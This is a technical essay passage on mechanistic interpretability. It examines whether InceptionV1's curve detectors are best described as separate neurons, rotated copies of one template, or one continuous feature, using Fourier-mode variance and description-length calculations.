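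Noise made up 56 percent of the variance in this input, but modes 2 and 3 each accounted for only 0.04 percent of the output's variance. The real response had more than 300 times as much in each. When the input was mode 1 without noise, the output contained only mode 1, so the block does not create the higher modes itself.

This rules out noise and the featurizer as the source of the higher modes, but it does not test the idea of separate detectors. The noise varied independently from one angle to the next, which spreads its variance evenly over hundreds of modes, with very little in each. Curve neurons, however, have smooth tuning curves, which concentrate their variance in the first few modes.

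If the detectors were separate and each had a Gaussian tuning curve with a standard deviation of σ radians, the variance in mode *n* would be proportional to exp(−*n*²σ²). Rotating a detector does not change the variance in each mode, so a family of rotated copies has the same shares of variance as a single detector. The last row of the table assumes a standard deviation of 20 degrees.

| Share of variance | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
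|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Raw response of the network | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Mode 1 plus noise, through the block | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Separate Gaussian detectors | 43% | 30% | 16% | 7% |

The separate detectors come close to the network's raw response. The match depends on the assumed width, and a standard deviation of 25 degrees would give 54, 31, 12 and 3 percent. But ordinary curve detectors with fairly narrow tuning should produce substantial second and third modes, so these modes are no reason to prefer one continuous feature over a family of neurons.

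The table also shows that, relative to mode 1, modes 2 and 3 have about half as much variance in the block as in the raw response. This makes the representation look more like a simple circle in the block than it is in the network. There is no sharp break after mode 3, since mode 4 contains most of the remaining 11 percent.

### Responses that repeat after 180 degrees

*Structuring Sparsity* cites an earlier finding by Olah and colleagues that some families of curve neurons repeat after 180 degrees instead of 360. It reinterprets these neurons as responding to mode 2, the second mode of the curve representation.

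The earlier work does not seem to support this. Olah and colleagues write that some features wrap around at 180 degrees because of symmetry, but they appear to mean edge and line detectors. The symmetry of lines, and of edges when a detector ignores which side is dark, is enough to explain the repetition, whether or not the network also represents curves continuously.

A neuron that responded only to mode 2 would be a poor curve detector, because it would respond equally to an arc that bulges upwards and one that bulges downwards. None of the ten curve neurons in mixed3b does this. The closest example in *Curve Detectors* is the echo, a weaker response to the opposite curve in earlier layers.

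Echoes require a mixture of odd and even modes. The response (cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/3 is 1 at the preferred angle and 0.33 on the opposite side, so it has an echo. If the two modes have equal weight, as in (cos θ + cos 2θ)/2, the response on the opposite side is 0, and mode 2 only makes the main peak narrower. A strong second mode in the curve block therefore does not imply that any neuron has an echo or repeats after 180 degrees.

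The continuous account may be more helpful for double curve detectors. A suitable mixture of modes can have two peaks, so a double curve detector could use the same representation of angle as the other neurons. Gorton's tests with stronger sparsity penalties give some support to the alternative, that these neurons combine separate features. But sparse autoencoders tend to learn narrow features even when the underlying quantity is continuous, so this evidence is inconclusive.

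### Neurons, weights and ReLUs

*Structuring Sparsity* describes the curve neurons and the sparse autoencoder features as fractured views of one underlying representation. It attributes the number of autoencoder features to the method that found them. That explanation is plausible for the autoencoder, whose sparsity penalty the researchers chose. It is less convincing for the neurons, because InceptionV1 learned narrow tuning curves without such a penalty, and its next layer receives these neurons' outputs after the ReLU.

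A later layer can use modes even though its inputs are neurons, because its weights can combine several neurons. The simplified circuit between four early and four later curve detectors, with weights of 1, *s*, −1 and *s* in each row, shows how this would work.

This circuit multiplies mode 1 by 2, mode 2 by −2*s* and the constant part by 2*s*. If *s* is zero, only mode 1 passes through, and removing an echo is the same operation here as removing mode 2. For the curve with an echo, the weighted sums in that case were 0.6, 0, −0.6 and 0, which is 0.6 cos θ at the four angles.

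This simplification is possible because each weight depends only on the difference between two angles. Olah and colleagues point out that a Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication, including convolution over a group. The four-detector circuit is a small example of this.

The ReLU then sets −0.6 to zero. The outputs are 0.6, 0, 0 and 0, which again contain a constant part and mode 2 as well as mode 1. Because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately but mixes the modes, it is simpler to describe in terms of neurons, even though the weights are simpler to describe in terms of modes. An account of curve detection that used only modes would have to track this mixing at every layer.

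The two descriptions are compatible in some respects. Suppose two neurons prefer angles 36 degrees apart and have Gaussian tuning curves with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. A curve one third of the way from the first angle to the second produces 84 percent of the maximum response in the first neuron and 49 percent in the second, so their responses together identify an angle that neither prefers. Neuroscientists call this a population code. Ten separate neurons can represent a continuous range of angles this way, but it is an open question whether later layers use the in-between values.

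### Evidence from other models

Bhalla and colleagues provide better evidence on this question, but for language models. They study manifolds, by which they mean curved, low-dimensional shapes that activations seem to lie on, though they admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". In Llama 3.1 8B, they find such shapes for temperatures, colours, years and days of the week.

Researchers then tested whether these curved shapes affect the model's output. For example, they moved the model's activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. The later layers therefore respond to intermediate values, which the curved shape alone could not show.

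Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of tiling and shared directions in sparse autoencoders and called it dilution. As they increased the number of active features on artificial data, the autoencoder went from using separate directions for separate regions, to using one small group of shared directions, to dilution.

In five kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on Llama, reconstruction kept improving on average as the number of features allowed per manifold rose well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. An autoencoder can also mix local detectors with periodic ones. Among the features for calendar years, some covered particular decades, while others responded to the last digit and so repeated every ten years.

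These results do not show that the curve neurons are fragments of a larger feature, because Bhalla and colleagues did not study InceptionV1 or any other vision network.

*Structuring Sparsity* applies block-sparse featurizers to two newer image models, though not to curves. The researchers rendered twelve 3D models under a simulated sun and found one block in DINOv3 whose strength followed the amount of light reaching the object. In SDXL, an image generator, they set a block associated with pretzels to different fixed values during part of generation. This produced different pretzels, which shows that positions within a block can affect a model's output.

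The curve experiment did not include such an intervention. One could move mixed3b's activations along the loop to an angle in one of the large gaps between the neurons' preferred angles, then compare mixed4a's response with its response to a real curve at that angle. If the response changed smoothly and matched the response to real curves, that would support the view that the network uses orientation as a continuous feature. If mixed4a responded only near the neurons' preferred angles, separate detectors would be the better description.

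## How much a group description saves

A researcher can describe InceptionV1's curve detectors as ten neurons, as one detector at ten angles, or as one continuous feature. If several descriptions fit equally well, a shorter one is usually preferable. In information theory, the description length of some data is the number of bits needed to state a model of the data and whatever the model leaves unexplained.

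If each of *N* features takes *T* bits to describe, separate descriptions take *NT* bits. A group description takes

*T* + *Na* + *E*

bits, where *T* is now the cost of a single template, *a* is the cost of naming one transformation, and *E* is the cost of listing the exceptions. The saving is (*N* − 1)*T* − *Na* − *E*.

Specifying one of 16 rotations takes only 4 bits. If the network has all 16 rotated copies of a template, the phrase "all rotations" replaces the list. If it has only ten, specifying which ten takes about 13 bits, because there are 8,008 possible selections. These descriptions are short, so the saving depends mostly on the length of the template and the number and size of the exceptions.

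### Ten curve detectors

Suppose ten curve detectors take input from ten earlier ones, with a 5×5 grid of weights for each pair. That makes 10 × 10 × 25 = 2,500 numbers. If the weights rotate with the features, the 250 weights into one detector determine all the others. The description then needs those 250 numbers, the angles of the detectors, and the differences between the actual weights and the rotated copies.

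The number of bits depends on how precisely we state each weight. *Structuring Sparsity* uses a standard formula: a number with variance *v* takes ½ log₂(*v*/*D*) bits on average if the allowed mean squared error is *D*. Allowing an error of 1 percent of the variance gives 3.32 bits per weight, so the 2,500 separate weights take 8,305 bits. The template takes 830 bits, and the 20 angles, each rounded to a multiple of 1.4 degrees, take another 160. If the rotated template fits within the allowed error, the total is 990 bits, a saving of 88 percent.

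Real weights will differ from the rotated template. If the mean squared error in the other 2,250 weights is a share *e* of their variance, correcting each one takes ½ log₂(*e*/0.01) bits:

| Error, as a share of the variance | Bits for corrections | Total bits | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 990 | 88% |
| 5% | 2,612 | 3,603 | 57% |
| 10% | 3,737 | 4,728 | 43% |
| 25% | 5,224 | 6,215 | 25% |
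| 50% | 6,349 | 7,340 | 12% |
| 91% | 7,321 | 8,312 | none |

The group description stays shorter until the errors are almost as large as the weights, but an error of 10 percent already halves the saving, from 86 percent to 43. The saving also depends on how precise the weights must be. If an error of 10 percent did no harm, it would not need correcting, and the saving would stay at 86 percent. An experimenter could find a reasonable tolerance by adding noise to the weights until the network's accuracy began to drop.

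Errors take fewer bits to describe when they are concentrated in a few places. Listing 100 exceptional weights, each with its position and value, takes about 1,450 bits and leaves a saving of 71 percent. If one of the ten detectors had completely different weights, describing it separately would take 830 bits and leave a saving of 78 percent.

A group description can also shorten the account of a single neuron. A circle detector that takes input from ten early curve detectors has 250 weights, arranged in ten grids of 25. If the grids are rotated copies of one another, 25 numbers are enough to describe all the weights.

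These figures apply to the most regular part of the circuit. A curve detector in mixed3b can receive input from all 256 neurons in mixed3a, and each input has a 5×5 grid of expanded weights, for a total of 6,400. Ten early curve detectors account for 250 of these, or about 4 percent.

### Errors from the pixel grid

Some of the errors would remain even if the network had learned a pattern that rotated perfectly, because its weights exist only at grid points. On a 5×5 grid, rotating the template by 36 degrees moves a weight from two places right of the centre to a point 1.62 places across and 1.18 down. A computer can divide that weight among the four nearest grid points, in portions of 0.51, 0.31, 0.11 and 0.07. The portions sum to 1, but their squares sum to only 0.37, so a sharp peak becomes weaker and blurred. The same rotation moves the corner weights outside the grid.

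*A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025) explains that this error disappears when the transformation maps the grid onto itself, as whole-pixel shifts and quarter-turns do. *FILTRA* (2021) adds one special case, a 45-degree turn of a 3×3 filter, which moves each of the eight outer weights one place around the centre. Among ten evenly spaced curve detectors, only those half a turn apart are exact rotated copies of each other on the grid.

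Interpolation distorts a smooth template less than a sharp one. A Gabor filter avoids interpolation entirely, because a computer can evaluate its formula at the grid points for any angle. *FILTRA* describes a network that leaves interpolation errors uncorrected because they do not reduce its performance much, which suggests that a network may not need an exact match.

### One Gabor filter for a whole dictionary

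Ordinary sparse coding learns every pattern separately, so its dictionary contains similar edges at many positions, angles and sizes. The model in Bergstra, Courville and Bengio's *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images* (2011) instead learns one generic filter and scales, rotates and shifts it to produce every dictionary element. Five randomly drawn numbers specify each element: two scales, an angle and two shifts.

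During training, the computer calculates how each copy should change to reduce the reconstruction error. It then traces these changes back through the transformations and combines them into one update to the generic filter. The filter started from random values and became an oriented edge much like a Gabor filter.

For 32×32-pixel images, an ordinary dictionary of 4,000 elements contains about 4.1 million numbers. If the generic filter also covers 32×32 pixels, the new model needs 1,024 numbers for the filter and 20,000 for the transformations, about 195 times fewer in total.

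The researchers trained both kinds of model on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 and tested them on new ones. For the same reconstruction error, the single-filter model needed about half as many coefficients. It learned a dictionary of 500 elements in about ten minutes, while the ordinary models took a few hours. A hundred images were more than enough to learn the filter.

The comparison gives the single-filter model two unfair advantages. The ordinary dictionaries had too little training data, and the larger ones contained copies of whole training images, so more data would probably narrow the gap. The ordinary model also had to learn each edge separately at every position. Convolution removes that need without rotation or scaling, so the experiment does not show how much those two transformations add.

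To use the single-filter model, Bergstra and colleagues had to choose the transformations and their ranges in advance. They suspect that a poor choice explains why their larger dictionaries did worse when they kept only a few coefficients. The model also has to interpolate whenever a transformed filter falls between pixels. They announced a test of whether the codes help classify images but reported no results, so the evidence concerns reconstruction only.

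Later work relaxed some of these choices. *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics* (2013) describes a model that adjusts the Gabor parameters to fit natural images. *Group Invariant Dictionary Learning* (Soh, 2020) allows several templates and any suitable group of transformations that matrices can represent. In one test on 1,000 artificial signals made from shifted copies of a few patterns, a method that assumed shifts found the patterns in about 30 rounds, while ordinary dictionary learning had not found them after 100. Soh concludes that building in a symmetry helps most when data are scarce or show only part of the symmetry.

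A large saving is possible without a group of rotations. If the eight filters that Lindeberg and colleagues modelled serve as templates, each 7×7 depthwise patch in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny can be described by a choice of template, a multiplier and a constant instead of 49 weights. Without retraining, this lowers accuracy by several points. The 1×1 convolutions, which contain most of the network's weights, are unchanged.

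### Counting the bits in activations

Description length can also measure how compactly a set of features describes a network's activations. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending activations to someone who has the decoder. For each input, the sender states which features are active and how strongly. With *L* active features out of *D*, and *B* bits for each strength, this takes at most about *L*(*B* + log₂ *D*) bits.

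For one autoencoder trained on GPT-2, a language model, 65 of 25,000 features are active at a time. Sending which features are active, and their strengths at 7 bits each, takes 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Sending the 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits but loses nothing, while the autoencoder captures only 93 percent of the variance.

The sparsest code takes more bits than some denser codes. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible 128-token text would need only one active feature per text, but identifying that feature would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993 bits, apparently because it multiplies *B* by log₂ *D* where its formula adds them.) On handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions used pen strokes as features, while sparser codes used nearly whole digits and denser ones used small fragments.

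A short description may still be hard to understand, as a compressed computer file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that people be able to understand each feature without knowing which others are active.

### Block size in DINOv3

*Structuring Sparsity* extends this method to block-sparse featurizers. The researchers trained 288 of them on the final layer of DINOv3. For each one, they added up the bits needed to identify the active blocks, specify the coordinates inside them and correct the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary.

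Grouping directions into blocks reduces the number of bits needed to identify the active ones. There are 4,950 ways to choose 2 active blocks out of 100, so identifying them takes about 12 bits. If each block has three directions, an ordinary autoencoder of the same size has 300 directions, 6 of them active. There are nearly a trillion ways to choose those 6, so identifying them takes about 40 bits. Both codes also need six coordinates, so the blocks save about 28 bits overall. This saving is useful only if the directions in a block tend to be active together, because otherwise the blocks will reconstruct the activations less accurately.

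The researchers allowed an error of 20 percent of the variance, since classification and segmentation (labelling image regions) had worked almost as well at that level. Depth estimation needed an error of about 10 percent or less. At 20 percent, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions. For a version whose directions within a block need not be perpendicular, the best size was one to three, so single directions were sometimes as good as any block. Description length changes little near these sizes, and the researchers consider the general advantage of blocks reliable, but not the exact sizes.

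The plotted results do not isolate the saving on names, because each curve keeps the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed as the blocks grow, so naming them always takes the same number of bits. Larger blocks shorten the description by leaving less error, until the extra coordinates add more bits than the lower error saves. A comparison at equal size could use 8,192 blocks of four directions with 16 blocks active, and 32,768 single directions with 64 active. Naming the active features would take about 164 bits with blocks and 664 without, but the single directions might leave less error.

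The measure also does not account for the shape of the activations inside a block. It calculates the description length of the coordinates from their variances alone, so points on a circle have the same description length as a shapeless cloud with the same variances. It does not show whether later layers use the coordinates or whether people can interpret them.

The DINOv3 result supports collecting directions into subspaces, but it does not test symmetry. In "group sparsity", a group is a set of directions, not a set of transformations. The calculation would count two blocks in full even if one were an exact rotated copy of the other.

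Even a calculation that accounted for the copies might barely change the total. Replacing ten blocks with one template and ten rotations mainly shortens the dictionary, which contributes close to zero bits per activation when there are many activations. Symmetry between features should therefore be easier to detect by counting the bits in a network's weights, as in the curve example.

The experiments by Erdogan and Lucic come closer to testing symmetry itself, since probes were more accurate with their equivariant autoencoder than with an ordinary one that had four times as many features. But they did not measure description length, and the larger reconstruction errors on some networks would offset part of any saving in bits.

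### Predicting missing members

A group description also implies which features should exist. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) distinguishes conciseness from novel empirical success, which means correctly predicting data that researchers did not use to form the explanation. "These ten of the 16 rotations" is concise but predicts no further features, whereas "all 16 rotations" is slightly shorter and predicts the other six, so it could turn out to be wrong.

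*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, a catalogue of the model's early neurons, raises the question of whether there might be a periodic table of low-level visual features. Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his table for undiscovered chemical elements. In 1871 he predicted the properties of one of them, gallium, which chemists discovered four years later.

The gaps between the curve detectors are a similar case, and Gorton later found features that fill several of them. This is a success for the group description, since neighbouring neurons might have responded to the intermediate curves in a way that no separate feature could capture. But the prediction was not very risky, because photographs contain curves at every angle and a sparse autoencoder tends to divide a continuous range into narrow features, so it would probably place some in the gaps.

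Researchers could run a more demanding test by rotating the 250-weight template to the angle of a missing feature and predicting that feature's incoming weights before calculating them. A close match would be hard to explain as an artifact of the autoencoder, which is trained only on activations, not on the earlier layer's weights. Mendeleev's prediction of gallium was convincing for a similar reason, since he specified the element's properties as well as its place in the periodic table.

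### Costs that the bit count omits

Olah and colleagues compare a feature family to a function that a compiler has copied into many parts of a program. Anyone who recognises the copies has to understand the function only once. But Olah and colleagues report that finding the copies took considerable work, neuron by neuron. Description length does not include this work, which automatic methods reduce but do not eliminate.

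Near-copies are a more serious problem. Olah and colleagues warn that one neuron may have slightly different connections or a small exception, which a description of the whole family would miss. In the curve example, correcting one weight takes about 14 bits, whether the difference is harmless or changes the network's answer on some images. The group description is a good starting point for finding these differences, because it predicts a value for every weight that can be compared with the actual one.

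A group description also saves nothing on features with no known family, such as many of those in mixed3b. Olah and colleagues think the vast majority of early features vary by rotation, hue or scale, and they hope an architecture with the right symmetries could make early vision ten times simpler to study. Features outside such families would limit that gain. If half of a layer's weights belonged to families that each saved 88 percent, the whole description would shrink by only 44 percent, and the other half would take up 89 percent of what remained.
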